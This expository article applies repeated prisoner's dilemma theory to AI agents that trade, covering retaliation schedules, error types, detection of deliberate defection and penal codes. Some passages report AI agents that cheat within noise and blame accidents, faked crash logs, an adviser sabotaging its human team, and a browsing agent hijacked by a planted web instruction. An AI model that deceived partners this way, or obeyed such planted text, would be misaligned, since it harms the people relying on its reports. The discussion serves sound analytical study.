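# Retaliation and reparation after defection among AI agents

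## The repeated game, its errors and the parts of a response

Agents that cooperate over a long period can usually gain in the short run by defecting, which means accepting what a partner gives and giving nothing back. Game theorists who study repeated games have long asked how the injured partner should respond and what the defector owes before the two resume cooperating. These questions now have practical importance for AI agents, meaning programs that buy, sell and negotiate on behalf of a person or a firm.

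Suppose that agent A supplies weather data to agent B in exchange for computing time. Each day both send their half at the same moment, so neither can wait to see what the other does. This goes well for forty days. On the forty-first, B releases the computing time and finds no data. A may have kept the data back to avoid the work of preparing it, or A may have meant to send it but the job that prepares the file crashed. It is also possible that the file arrived and the log B consults failed to record it. B has to choose its move for day forty-two without knowing which of these happened. If B ignores a deliberate defection, A has reason to repeat it, but if B retaliates against a fault, it may wreck an exchange that both agents wanted.

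### A single round

Each day's exchange is a prisoner's dilemma. The name comes from a story about two arrested accomplices, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) also gives a version closer to trade. Bill has a blue cap and would prefer a red one, Rose has a red cap and would prefer a blue one, and each would most like to have both. Each decides separately whether to hand over their cap or keep it. Bill is better off keeping his whatever Rose does, and the same is true for Rose. But both would rather swap than keep the caps they started with.

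Four letters stand for the possible payoffs. The values 5, 3, 1 and 0, which the political scientist Robert Axelrod used in 1984, have become common.

- T, the temptation, is 5. It goes to an agent that defects while its partner cooperates.
- R, the reward, is 3. Each agent receives it when both cooperate.
- P, the punishment, is 1. Each agent receives it when both defect. Despite the name, P is only a payoff, and agents can end up with it when nobody is punishing anybody.
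- S, the sucker's payoff, is 0. It goes to an agent that cooperates while its partner defects.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | A 3, B 3 | A 0, B 5 |
| **A defects** | A 5, B 0 | A 1, B 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defection is therefore better for A in both cases, and the same is true for B. Two agents that each pursue their own payoff get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each by cooperating. This argument requires only that T > R > P > S. For repeated play, theorists usually add that R must be at least the average of T and S, so that two agents cannot do better by taking turns exploiting each other. Here, taking turns would give each agent an average of 2.5 a round, less than the 3 from cooperating.

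These payoffs reward defection slightly more than a plain swap would. If each agent valued what it held at 1 and what it wanted at 3, the encyclopedia's formula for exchange would set T at 4, the sum of the two. With T at 5, an agent gains 2 points by defecting on a cooperator and only 1 by defecting on a defector.

Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices from which no player can gain by changing its own choice alone. If the game is played only once, nothing can change that, because there is no later round in which to respond to a defection.

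### Repetition and the threat of punishment

Repetition encourages cooperation only if the agents do not know when the game will end. Suppose both know that day 100 is the last. Neither has anything to lose by defecting that day, so both will. Since cooperating on day 99 cannot change that, both defect on day 99 as well, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier day, back to the first. People do not play this way. In early 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, two mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, persuaded a pair of colleagues to play a hundred rounds, and they did not simply defect throughout. John Nash commented on a draft of Flood and Dresher's report that human players could hardly reason backwards through a hundred moves, and he distinguished their game from one with no fixed end.

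In most later work, the game has no fixed last round. After each round it continues with probability δ, called the discount factor. The discount factor can also represent impatience, so that a payoff one round away counts for δ times as much as the same payoff now, a payoff two rounds away for δ² times as much, and so on. The mathematics is nearly the same under either reading. With δ at 0.9, a stream of 3 points per round is worth 3 + 2.7 + 2.43 and so on, or 30 in total. With δ at 0.2, the same stream is worth only 3.75, because the agents will probably not meet again or care little about later payoffs.

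An agent in an open-ended game needs a strategy, a rule for choosing each move based on the history so far. Two strategies are standard reference points.

**Grim trigger** cooperates until its partner defects once, then defects in every remaining round. Nash had already described this rule in his comments to Flood and Dresher.

**Tit for tat** cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move. Anatol Rapoport entered it in the two computer tournaments that Axelrod ran around 1980, and it won both.

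Grim trigger is the simplest illustration of how a threat can support cooperation. Against a partner that follows it, an agent with δ = 0.9 earns 30 by always cooperating. If it defects at once, it earns 5 in that round and then 1 point a round from mutual defection, which adds 9 for a total of 14. At δ = 0.2, defecting earns more than cooperating, 5.25 against 3.75, because the later rounds of punishment hardly count.

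So two agents that both follow grim trigger are in equilibrium when δ is high enough. Subgame perfection is a stricter test, which requires that no agent could gain by changing its strategy after any history, including one in which an agent has already defected. It rules out threats that the injured agent would be better off not carrying out. Grim trigger's threat passes this test at high δ because, once both agents expect permanent defection, an agent that cooperated alone would get 0 instead of 1.

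The general result is the folk theorem, so named because game theorists knew it in the 1950s before anyone had published it. When agents value future payoffs enough, the threat of punishment can sustain almost any pattern of play that gives each agent more than it could secure against a hostile partner. In the running example that minimum is 1, which an agent can always get by defecting. Steady cooperation gives both agents more than 1, and so does a lopsided arrangement in which B always cooperates and A defects every third day. A then averages about 3.7 and B averages 2, which B accepts because it would otherwise get 1. Permanent mutual defection is also an equilibrium.

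The theorem therefore shows that cooperation is possible but gives no reason to expect it, as Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber note in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*. Two agents that could cooperate still have to arrive at rules that let them do so. In the paper's experiment, 384 people played repeated prisoner's dilemmas with a continuation probability of 7/8. In the main conditions, a random error also reversed each intended move with probability 1/8. Participants cooperated 49 to 61 per cent of the time where the payoffs allowed a cooperative equilibrium, and 32 per cent of the time where constant defection was the only equilibrium. The possibility of sustaining cooperation evidently mattered, but a substantial number of players in every condition seemed to defect throughout.

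### Two kinds of error

Grim trigger and tit for tat both respond to what the partner did. In the weather-data case, B has two different doubts, one about what A did and one about whether A meant to do it.

In an execution error, an agent means to cooperate but its action comes out as a defection, or the reverse. When the job crashed, the data never existed, so B received 0 that day and A received 5, just as if A had defected on purpose. In a perception error, an agent acts as it meant to but its partner observes the action wrongly. In the case of the faulty log, both agents received 3, and only B's record is wrong.

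Papers define these errors differently. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (2025) limits implementation errors to failures to cooperate, for instance because an agent lacks the resources to help, and assumes that an agent that intends to defect always does. Fudenberg and his co-authors also allow an intended defection to come out as cooperation. Au and Nau (2006), in *Is it Accidental or Intentional?*, call the small probability of such accidents the noise level. Ioannou (2014), in *Asymptotic behavior of strategies in the repeated prisoner’s dilemma game*, divides perception errors into misreading a partner's last action and misreading one's own. For example, if software agent A's records wrongly show that it sent a delivery, A will take B's retaliation for an unprovoked attack.

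In practice, the two kinds of error differ in who holds the evidence. In Fudenberg and colleagues' experiment, participants learned when chance had reversed their own move, but for their partner they saw only the resulting move. An agent that defects through an execution error may therefore know that it did not choose to defect but be unable to prove it. After a perception error, the accused agent has no sign that anything is wrong until the other agent retaliates. Either error can cause a false alarm, a response triggered although no agent chose to defect.

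Errors do little damage by themselves. If two agents always intend to cooperate, never retaliate, and make execution errors in a tenth of their moves, each averages 2.89 points a round, compared with 3 without errors. The larger losses come from the responses to errors, as when a single mistake makes two tit-for-tat agents take turns defecting. But B cannot solve this problem by overlooking every defection, because a partner could then easily exploit it by defecting on purpose.

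### The parts of a response

A schedule is a rule that sets what triggers a response, how large the response is, how long it lasts and how it ends. *Background to Axelrod’s Tournament*, part of the documentation for the Axelrod software library for running such contests, gives the example of a player that cooperates until its partner defects three times in a row and then defects forever. This rule differs from grim trigger only in what triggers the response, because grim trigger responds to a single defection.

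| Part | Grim trigger | Tit for tat | Three in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | One observed defection | One observed defection | Three observed defections running |
| Size | Cooperation withdrawn | Cooperation withdrawn | Cooperation withdrawn |
| Length | All later rounds | One round for each defection | All later rounds |
| Return | Never | After the partner cooperates once | Never |
| Reparation | None | One round of unreturned cooperation | None |
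| Whom it falls on | The partner | The partner | The partner |

The **trigger** is the evidence an agent acts on. It may be a single missed delivery, a run of them, or a failure rate above some limit. Leniency is a property of the trigger and means not retaliating at the first observed defection. Of the three rules, only the last is lenient.

**Size** is how much the response takes from the defector in each round. Players can't choose the size in the prisoner's dilemma, because they can punish only by defecting. Defection takes 3 points from a cooperating partner, the difference between R and S, and 4 from a defecting partner. Trading agents can adjust the size more finely. B could cut the computing time by a tenth, ask for data in advance, or raise its price.

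**Length** is the number of rounds a response lasts. Length and size together determine the total loss a would-be defector must weigh against its gain. Length also determines the loss from a false alarm, which usually falls on both sides because an agent that withholds cooperation tends to lose its partner's cooperation too.

**Return** is the condition for going back to cooperation. Forgiveness means returning to cooperation after retaliating. Tit for tat is forgiving in this sense, and grim trigger is not. The condition may be a date, an act by the defector, or both, and it works only if the two agents agree on whether it has been met.

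**Reparation** is something of value that the defector gives to the injured agent. It can be a payment or an action. Tit for tat includes a small reparation by action. The agents move simultaneously, so a defector that wants a tit-for-tat agent to resume cooperating must first cooperate while that agent is still defecting. In that round, the injured agent receives 5 and the defector receives 0.

The last part is **whom the response falls on**. In a two-player game, it can only fall on the other player. In a market, B might boycott only A, every agent that A's operator runs, or every agent built on the same software as A. Agents that A never harmed might join the boycott.

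### How AI agents differ from people and firms

Economists developed this theory for people, firms and states, which have stable identities and bear the consequences of their own conduct. Part of it applies unchanged to software. Axelrod's tournaments were contests between programs, and Au and Nau present the repeated prisoner's dilemma as an abstract model of systems in which many agents interact. But some of the theory's assumptions about the players hold less well for AI agents.

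One of them is that there is a single, lasting player to respond to. An operator can copy an agent, restart it, or alter it between rounds. A restart that wipes the agent's memory also wipes the schedule. Even grim trigger, which has to remember only whether the partner has ever defected, will start cooperating again if it loses that memory. An altered agent may follow a different rule under the same name, so it is unclear whether yesterday's defector still exists. An agent with a bad record can also come back under a new name, which is called whitewashing. Copying also caused problems in the tournaments. In a 2004 contest held to mark the twentieth anniversary of Axelrod's book, a team from the University of Southampton entered 60 programs that recognised one another by their opening moves. Some of them then sacrificed their own scores to raise a teammate's, and the team took the first three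 places.

AI agents also act for someone else. The payoffs in the table belong to the operators, and a loss of 3 points deters agent A only if A's rule takes that loss into account or if the operator notices it and changes the rule. A fixed program that defects every tenth day will keep doing so however B responds. Retaliation against such a program may still limit B's losses, but it will not change A's behavior. It may also harm an operator who never chose the defection and does not know it happened. People who hire human agents face a similar problem, though an employee can understand a warning and pass it on.

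The remaining difference can help the injured agent, because B can sometimes read a program's rules, which it cannot do with a human trader's intentions. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term "program equilibrium" for the case in which players submit programs that can read one another's source code before they move. If B could inspect A's code and logs, it might establish that the job crashed and that A had meant to deliver, which it could not prove by watching A's moves alone. B would need the operator's consent and some assurance that the code it is shown is the code that runs.

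## Deciding whether a defection has occurred

When B finds no data on day forty-one, it has to judge whether A withheld the file on purpose. This judgment depends on how common deliberate defectors are, how often accidents happen, and what A does before and after.

### What a single defection proves

In the simplest case, B has just met A. Suppose that 10 per cent of the agents in B's market always intend to defect, the other 90 per cent always intend to cooperate, and chance reverses 5 per cent of all intended actions. Among 1,000 new partners, 100 are defectors, and 95 of them defect in the first round. Of the 900 cooperators, 45 defect by accident. B therefore sees 140 defections, 95 of them deliberate, so a partner that defects in the first round has a 95/140, or about 68 per cent, chance of being a defector. If B retaliated against every first-round defection, almost a third of its retaliation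 would hit cooperators.

B can use Bayes' rule to extend the calculation to later rounds, starting with odds of 1 to 9 that A is a defector. A defector's move comes out as a defection 95 per cent of the time and a cooperator's 5 per cent of the time, so each observed defection multiplies the odds by 19. After one defection the odds are 19 to 9. After two in a row they are 361 to 9, a probability of about 98 per cent. A cooperative move divides the odds by 19, so a defection followed by cooperation returns the probability to 10 per cent.

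**Tit for two tats** reduces false alarms by defecting only after its partner has defected twice in a row. The biologist John Maynard Smith entered it in Axelrod's second tournament, and many of the people in Fudenberg and colleagues' experiment also waited for a second or third defection before retaliating. If the partner always means to cooperate but errs 5 per cent of the time, tit for tat raises a false alarm every 20 rounds on average, and tit for two tats every 420. This advantage shrinks quickly as errors become more common. Au and Nau calculate that with a 10 per cent error rate, a game of 200 rounds has an 84 per cent chance of containing two errors in a row and a 16 per cent chance of containing three.

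After forty days of deliveries, B can rule out that A always defects, but A may have changed. If a partner has a 1 per cent chance each day of switching to permanent defection, one missing file makes a switch only about 17 per cent likely. Two missing files in a row raise that to about 80 per cent, and three to about 99 per cent. An agent with a good record therefore deserves more leniency than a stranger, at least if permanent defection is the only risk.

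### Cheating within the error rate

A partner that knows B is waiting for two defections in a row can defect every second round and, without errors, average 4 points a round while B averages 1.5. Tit for two tats lost to a program of this kind, TESTER, in Axelrod's second tournament.

A more careful cheater defects at random. If A deliberately defects in 10 per cent of rounds and chance still reverses 5 per cent of actions, B sees a defection in 14 per cent of rounds, compared with 5 per cent from an honest partner. Each observed defection multiplies the odds that A is cheating by only 2.8, and each cooperative move multiplies them by 0.91. Starting from even odds, B needs about 50 rounds to reach odds of 19 to 1 that A is cheating. Starting from 1 to 9, it needs nearly 90. The table shows how many rounds B needs from even odds at other rates of cheating, and how much the cheater gains over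 those rounds if its partner keeps cooperating.

| Deliberate defections | Observed defections | Rounds to reach 19 to 1 | Cheater's extra points by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of rounds | 23% of rounds | 16 | 6 |
| 10% | 14% | 50 | 9 |
| 5% | 9.5% | 170 | 16 |
| 2% | 6.8% | 960 | 34 |

The modest cheater gains less per round, but more in total before B can be confident that it is cheating. Slow detection also weakens the threat of punishment. A punishment that starts 50 rounds from now has about half a per cent of the weight of an immediate one if the discount factor is 0.9, and about 60 per cent if it is 0.99.

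Language models, which generate text and underlie many current AI agents, may be open to the same trick. *Teaching AI Agents to Play Nice*, an informal account of a weekend project, describes five-round games between models including Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2. When one in ten cooperative moves accidentally became a defection, the models tended to excuse defections. When one in five did, they began to retaliate after several defections in a row. A cheater added to the games that defected only when it could blame an accident did better than one that defected in every round. The account gives no scores, so it shows only that the tactic can work.

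### Judging a block of rounds

B can also count A's deliveries over a longer period. In *Repeated Principal-Agent Games with Discounting*, Radner (1985) analysed such **review strategies** for an employer who sees whether each period's work succeeds but not how hard the worker tried. The employer pays a constant wage throughout a review phase, then compares the number of successes with a quota. The quota is the average number an honest worker would achieve, minus a margin of error. If the worker meets it, a new review phase starts; if not, the two sides first stop cooperating for a fixed penalty phase.

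Longer reviews separate honest workers from shirkers more reliably, because chance variation in the count grows only with the square root of the number of periods. Radner lets the margin grow faster than that square root but more slowly than the review itself. An honest worker's risk of failing therefore falls towards zero as reviews lengthen, and the margin shrinks to a negligible share of the work. If both sides are patient enough, they can get as close as they like to the payoffs of full cooperation.

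Suppose B reviews A every 100 days and accepts up to 10 missing files. An honest A with a 5 per cent error rate fails about 1 per cent of reviews. If A also defects at random on 10 per cent of days, it fails about 84 per cent of them.

A cheater can do better by keeping count. If A has lost only three files to accidents by day 93, it can withhold the last seven and still pass. Radner points out that a worker has no reason to try once the quota is either met or out of reach. He suggests giving the worker a share of any successes above the quota and making the penalty longer the further the worker falls short. Both changes seem to help, though Radner did not know whether they would give the best possible result.

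Another remedy is to keep the running count secret. *Performance Feedback in Long-Run Relationships* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2024) compares letting the players see the performance signals with showing them only to a principal or mediator. Secrecy can improve the outcome at a given level of patience, but it does not make outcomes approach full efficiency any faster as the players become more patient. Secrecy would help B even less, because A knows what it sent and can keep its own count.

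*Test-then-Punish* (Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues, 2026) replaces the quota with a formal statistical test. Players agree to randomise between actions in fixed proportions, but they see only the actions that result. They punish permanently once the test rejects the hypothesis that a partner is keeping to the agreement. A partner that may fail in 5 per cent of rounds poses much the same problem.

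In one version of the test, B updates a running score after each round. B estimates A's actual defection rate from the earlier rounds, divides the probability of A's latest move at that rate by its probability at the agreed rate, and multiplies the score by the result. If A is honest, the chance that the score ever reaches 100 is at most 1 per cent, however long the game lasts. Unlike the Bayesian calculation above, this test does not require B to assume in advance how often a cheater would defect. The paper also bounds how much a cheater can gain without triggering the test. If payoffs run from 0 to 1, a partner whose defection rate stays within 2 percentage points of the agreed rate gains at most 0.02 a round.

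The continuous test is weak in B's situation because it pools all past rounds, so a partner with a long clean record can cheat undetected for some time. Capitaine and colleagues prove that the test eventually detects partners who cheat at a constant rate, but they have no such guarantee for partners who vary it. Their alternative tests each block of rounds separately and ignores earlier blocks. It works against any pattern of cheating, though a cheater can still stay just inside the threshold or move its most profitable defections to the start of the block. However, the risk of a false alarm starts afresh with every block. At the 1 per cent risk in the example, an honest A has about an even chance of failing at least one of its first 60 reviews. A single failure would end the exchange under permanent punishment, but would lead to only one penalty phase in Radner's scheme.

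### Learning the partner's usual rule

Counts and quotas don't capture the order in which a partner cooperates and defects. But many programs follow simple rules, so a single departure is easy to notice. Au and Nau based their Derived Belief Strategy (DBS) on this idea.

1. DBS distinguishes four situations according to what the two players did in the previous round. For each, it estimates how likely the partner is to cooperate next, giving recent rounds more weight. At the start it assumes that the partner plays tit for tat.
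2. If the partner makes the same move several times running in one situation, DBS adopts a fixed rule, such as "after mutual cooperation, it cooperates".
3. When a move breaks a fixed rule, DBS keeps the rule for the time being and counts a violation. The count returns to zero if the partner follows the rule the next time the situation arises.
4. When the count passes a threshold, DBS concludes that the partner has changed and begins to learn new rules. It uses the old ones as a stopgap until the partner's moves contradict them too often. The most successful version had a threshold of four, so it took a fifth violation to convince it.
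5. To choose its own move, DBS looks 60 rounds ahead, assumes that the partner will keep to the current rules, and picks the move with the highest expected total.

If B used DBS, it would have learned from forty days of exchange that A delivers after a day on which both delivered. The missing file on day forty-one would count as one violation, and B would still release its computing time on day forty-two. If A delivered on that day and the next, the count would return to zero, and B would have treated the missing file as an accident.

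Au and Nau entered nine versions of DBS in a 2005 tournament with 165 programs, 200 rounds per game and a 10 per cent error rate. Seven finished in the top ten, and the best came third, behind two programs whose teammates deliberately lost to them. The table compares that version with two simpler rules. The last two columns cover only games against programs outside such teams.

| | Rank | Average score | Rounds in which both cooperated | Rounds in which only it cooperated |
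|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBS, best version | 3 | 408.0 | 54% | 15% |
| Tit for two tats | 30 | 388.4 | 55% | 20% |
| Tit for tat | 33 | 388.2 | 33% | 20% |

DBS kept cooperation going about as often as tit for two tats, and its partners exploited it less. Noise detection probably accounts for much of this success, since another program Au and Nau entered, which learned its partner's behavior from weighted averages alone, came around 30th in three runs of the tournament and around 70th in the other two. But the other programs in the tournament behaved mostly predictably, and none of them could learn how DBS worked beforehand.

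The method is of little use against a partner that randomises, because it may never find a fixed rule for the partner to break. It also reacts slowly to a partner that really has changed, because it tolerates several defections first. Au and Nau accept this delay because they found it hard to restore cooperation after both sides had started defecting. A partner that knew the procedure could exploit the reset in step 3 by repeatedly defecting once and then cooperating twice, which would keep the violation count from rising above one. Au and Nau thought a statistical test would be better than a simple count.

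### Reading intent in AI agents

Language models are less predictable than the programs of 2005. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) matched the play of several models to standard strategies and found that the models departed from the closest strategy in 7 to 21 per cent of rounds, depending on the model. At 21 per cent, B in the opening example would need four defections in a row, instead of two, to be 95 per cent sure that a new partner was a defector. The model chooses these departures, so they are not accidents in the usual sense. B can treat them as noise when it predicts A's behavior, but they do not show that A meant to cooperate.

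*Intention Inference Under Execution Noise* (2026) gives an agent an explicit estimate of its partner's intention, which the agent updates as it sees the partner's moves. The estimate helped against partners that reciprocate, but it became fragile when both sides were inferring each other's intentions and errors were frequent. It also lowered the agent's payoff against partners it could have exploited. Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation, a method for agents that learn by trial and error, relies on a learned defection detector.

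The timing of an agent's failures can be better evidence of defection than their frequency. In *Detection of adversarial intent in Human-AI teams using LLMs* (2026), a language model reads the record of a trivia game and judges whether an AI adviser is sabotaging its human teammates. According to the model's instructions, an honest adviser will also make mistakes on hard questions, but a saboteur answers correctly when all its teammates are right and may side with the mistaken ones when the team is split. B could likewise check whether A's files go missing mostly on the days when they are worth most. To avoid this pattern, a cheater would have to give up its most profitable defections.

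Even a deliberate act by A may not reflect what A's operator wanted. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) distinguishes malicious operators from benign ones whose agents cause harm, either because someone configured the agent badly or because outside text redirected it. In one example, a browsing agent reads an instruction planted on a web page and starts sending data to an attacker. The owner of the affected system sees only the strange requests. If something similar happened to A, B would see a well-planned defection that neither A's operator nor A's original instructions had called for.

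### What logs, explanations and inspection add

The closest evidence on how much A's logs would help B comes from research on failure attribution, which tries to identify the agent and the step that caused a team of AI agents to fail. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 220 failed runs from three systems, had experts label the cause of each, and tested how well language models could find it. Given full logs and the correct answer to the task, their standard method named the right agent 66 per cent of the time and the right step 30 per cent of the time. Given only the agents' outputs, without their inputs or configuration, it scored 54 and 17 per cent. Being able to re-run the system raised accuracy on the step to 33 per cent but barely helped with the agent.

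B normally sees only A's outputs. Full logs would help, but a judge that picks the wrong agent a third of the time is a poor basis for heavy retaliation. *DCFA* (2026) also criticises existing methods for shallow reasoning and for performing worse on long logs. These studies look for the cause of a failure, which may be an honest mistake, so their scores don't measure how well a model can recognise intent.

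Researchers also disagree about what counts as the cause. *DCFA* looks for the earliest mistake whose correction could have prevented the failure. Chen and colleagues blame a later agent if its job was to catch the mistake and it didn't. Suppose a faulty sensor feed corrupts A's file and A's checking program misses the error. The earliest-mistake rule points to the feed, while Chen and colleagues' rule points to the checker. Two agents that want to use attribution as a trigger should agree on one rule before anything goes wrong.

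The logs in these experiments were genuine, but A controls its own logs, and their value to B depends on how easily a cheater could produce the same ones. Suppose a crash report follows 90 per cent of real accidents, and cheaters fake one after 30 per cent of their defections. A report then cuts the odds of deliberate defection to a third. For the new partner in the opening example, the probability falls from 68 to 41 per cent. If cheaters could always fake a report, B would learn almost nothing from one. B can trust records more when A cannot alter them afterwards, for example because a third party stores them as they are written. B should also insist on seeing logs after every failure, since otherwise A can show only the ones that help its case. A simpler safeguard against perception errors is for B's system to sign a receipt for each file, which A can produce when B's own log is wrong.

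An explanation without records is weaker evidence, because a cheater can offer the same one. Au and Nau (2006), in *Maintaining Cooperation in Noisy Environments*, doubt that any communication protocol can reliably identify accidents between agents that do not fully trust each other. An explanation can still be convincing if it fits a long record of good conduct. In *Teaching AI Agents to Play Nice*, agents that had not been told to lie admitted when they had cheated on purpose. The planted cheaters, told to blame every defection on a mistake, began to look suspicious because they never admitted to cheating on purpose. That clue would disappear if cheaters learned to confess occasionally.

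The order in which the two sides give their accounts also matters. Wiseman (2024) studies an employer whose judgement of a worker's performance is subjective. Earlier schemes for sustaining effort in this setting break down when small private changes in payoffs are possible. Wiseman shows that some effort becomes sustainable if both sides can make announcements simultaneously, even though the announcements are free and unverifiable. Similarly, A and B could each report how the day's exchange went before seeing the other's report, so that neither could adjust its story to match.

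## How long and how hard to retaliate

Once B has decided to respond to the missing file, it has to choose how much to take from A and for how long. B can reasonably start by considering the shortest response that would make A regret a deliberate defection.

### The shortest deterrent

Suppose that after A defects, both agents defect for N rounds and then go back to cooperating. A gains T − R in the round in which it defects. In each of the next N rounds it loses R − P, the difference between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. With discounting, the response deters A if

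T − R ≤ (R − P)(δ + δ² + … + δ^N).

In the running example, T − R and R − P are both 2, so the sum of the discount terms has to reach 1. At δ = 0.9, one round gives 0.9 and two give 1.71, so N = 2 is enough. At δ = 0.6, two rounds give 0.96 and three give 1.18, so N = 3. At δ = 0.5, the sum goes from 0.5 to 0.75 to 0.875 but never reaches 1, so no finite punishment deters A. Even grim trigger only makes A indifferent.

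If B can also choose the size of its response, it can trade size against length. At δ = 0.9, A has to lose 2.22 points if the response lasts one round, 1.17 points a round if it lasts two, and 0.34 points a round if it lasts ten. A's total loss has to rise from 2.22 to 3.41 points as B spreads the response out, because A discounts later losses.

All this assumes that B notices every defection. If B notices only half of them, A's expected loss halves, and the shortest retaliation that deters A at δ = 0.9 rises from two rounds to three. If B notices only a quarter, it rises to six rounds.

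Theorists started with permanent punishments. In an early result that Fudenberg and Maskin credit to James Friedman, players respond to any deviation by returning to the one-shot equilibrium for the rest of the game. In the prisoner's dilemma, this strategy is called grim trigger. If agents make no errors, there is little reason to object to it, because they never have to carry out a threat that works, so making the punishment longer than necessary does them no harm.

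### When accidents trigger retaliation

Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, worked out what changes when accidents can set off the punishment. They studied a cartel, a group of firms that keep the price high by limiting their output. Each firm sees only the market price, not the others' output, and the price falls when a member overproduces but also when demand is weak. The firms therefore agree on a trigger price. When the market price drops below it, they all produce what they would without a cartel for a fixed number of periods, and then limit their output again.

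In the equilibrium no firm ever cheats, and every firm knows this, so when the price falls they all understand that demand was weak. They start the price war anyway. This is rational because no firm can gain by holding back its output alone during the price war, and because excusing low prices would make overproducing profitable and the cartel would fall apart. Green and Porter give the example of an industry with a 2.5 per cent chance each week of starting a ten-week price war, figures close to Porter's estimates for American rail freight in the 1880s. Such a cartel would spend a fifth of its time in price wars.

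The same reasoning applies to A and B. Suppose that any defection they observe, by either of them, starts N rounds of mutual defection. Chance reverses each move with a fixed probability, including moves made during the retaliation, and both agents see the moves that result. Values are averages per round, meaning the discounted total multiplied by 1 − δ, so a steady stream of 3 points is worth 3. Retaliation then deters a deliberate defection if

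(1 − δ) × one-round gain ≤ δ × rise in trigger probability × value lost.

At a 5 per cent error rate, two agents that mean to cooperate average 2.95 points each per round, and two that mean to defect average 1.15. An agent that deliberately defects on a cooperator expects 4.70, about 1.76 more than it would get by cooperating. Defecting also raises the probability of triggering retaliation from 0.0975 to 0.9525, an increase of 0.855.

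The value lost depends on how much cooperation is worth once the agents allow for interruptions. Write u for the 2.95 points, w for the 1.15 points and q for the trigger probability of 0.0975 when both agents are honest. The value of the whole arrangement is then

v = w + (1 − δ)(u − w) / (1 − δ + δq(1 − δ^N)).

With δ = 0.9 and N = 2, v is 2.69. Two rounds of retaliation delay the return to that value, and the resulting loss is 19 per cent of the difference between 2.69 and 1.15, or 0.29. The left side of the condition is 0.18 and the right side is 0.9 × 0.855 × 0.29, or about 0.23, so two rounds are enough to deter defection. With one round, the right side is only 0.13 and the condition fails.

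The table repeats the calculation at other error rates, with δ at 0.9 throughout.

| Error rate | Shortest deterrent | Value at that length | Value at N = 10 | Value under grim trigger | Value of constant mutual defection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2 rounds | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 1.00 |
| 5% | 2 | 2.69 | 2.29 | 2.11 | 1.15 |
| 10% | 3 | 2.38 | 2.05 | 1.88 | 1.29 |
| 15% | 4 | 2.18 | 1.96 | 1.83 | 1.43 |
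| 20% | 10 | 1.95 | 1.95 | 1.84 | 1.56 |

Errors make long punishments more harmful, because honest agents now go through them too. At an error rate of 5 per cent, lengthening the punishment from two rounds to ten lowers each agent's payoff by 0.4 points a round and deters no additional defections. But errors also make longer punishments necessary. At 15 per cent, a deliberate defection raises the chance of retaliation by only 0.6, because accidents would often have started it anyway. A cheater also has less to lose, because accidents keep interrupting the cooperation it puts at risk. Above an error rate of about 21.7 per cent, no length of mutual defection deters cheating at δ = 0.9.

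Greater patience helps only a little here, moving the limit to about 24.5 per cent at δ = 0.99. *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2023) gives a general bound on how strong players' incentives can be. The bound depends on the players' patience, the precision of their monitoring and how much their payoffs vary during normal play.

These figures hold only for execution errors. After a perception error, A and B would disagree about which round of the schedule they were in. Green and Porter's firms don't have this problem because they all see the same price, so they can start and end a price war together.

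### Lowering the price of deterrence

At a 5 per cent error rate, retaliation takes about 0.11 points from an honest agent for every point it takes from a cheater, because accidents trigger it with probability 0.0975 and a deliberate defection raises that probability by 0.855. Deterring a gain of 1.76 points therefore takes at least 0.2 points a round from an honest agent, which caps the value of cooperation at 2.75. At 15 per cent, the honest agent loses 0.47 points for every point the cheater loses, and the cap falls to 2.22. As long as any observed defection leads to mutual defection, these caps don't depend on δ, so agents can't exceed them by being more patient.

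Better evidence raises the cap. Suppose agents can prove half of their accidents in a way a cheater could not fake, and a proven accident does not trigger retaliation. With a 5 per cent error rate, δ = 0.9 and N = 2, the value of cooperation then rises from 2.69 to 2.81. B can safely excuse a proven accident, but not every defection it merely believes was accidental.

B can also wait for stronger evidence and then respond more harshly. At δ = 0.99, cooperation is worth 2.66 if the agents retaliate for two rounds after any defection. They could instead retaliate only when both have defected in the same round. Honest agents do this by accident once in 400 rounds, and a partner's deliberate defection makes it 19 times as likely. Because it is still rare, the retaliation has to last 27 rounds to deter defection, but the value of cooperation rises to 2.85. A long punishment can therefore reduce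 that value only slightly if honest agents seldom trigger it. Radner's long review phases rely on the same fact. The method works only for patient agents. At δ = 0.9, no length of mutual defection would be a sufficient deterrent with such a rare trigger.

Another option is to punish only the agent that appears to have defected. Green and Porter's firms could not do this, because the price did not reveal which firm had overproduced. *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* (Levine and colleagues, 1994) shows that the folk theorem still holds when the public evidence is noisy, provided, roughly, that a deviation by one player never produces the same distribution of outcomes as a deviation by another. A and B meet this condition if both can see which of them defected. If they are patient enough, they could then get close to 2.95 by moving value from the apparent defector to the other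 agent, as penance and payments do, whereas mutual defection destroys that value.

Agents can also reduce the temptation to defect. Green and Porter note that the best cartel of this kind gives up some profit in normal periods so that it needs fewer and shorter price wars. A and B could trade in smaller instalments, which would lower the gain from a single defection relative to the value of future trade.

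### Severe punishment with a reward at the end

Mutual defection is easy to carry out as a punishment because neither agent gains by leaving it early. A harsher punishment may require the defector's participation or leave the injured agent worse off, which gives each a reason to skip it. Abreu (1988) solved this problem in *On the Theory of Infinitely Repeated Games with Discounting* with a penal code, which assigns each player a punishment. The code is optimal if each punishment is the worst subgame-perfect equilibrium outcome for that player. A player who departs from its own punishment has to restart it.

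Suppose that A and B can also disrupt each other's systems, but that doing so always lowers the disrupting agent's own payoff in that round. If both disrupt, each gets −3. An agent whose partner disrupts does best by defecting, which gives it −1. The agents agree that after any deviation both will disrupt for one round and then return to cooperation, and that if either skips the disruption, both will disrupt for another round.

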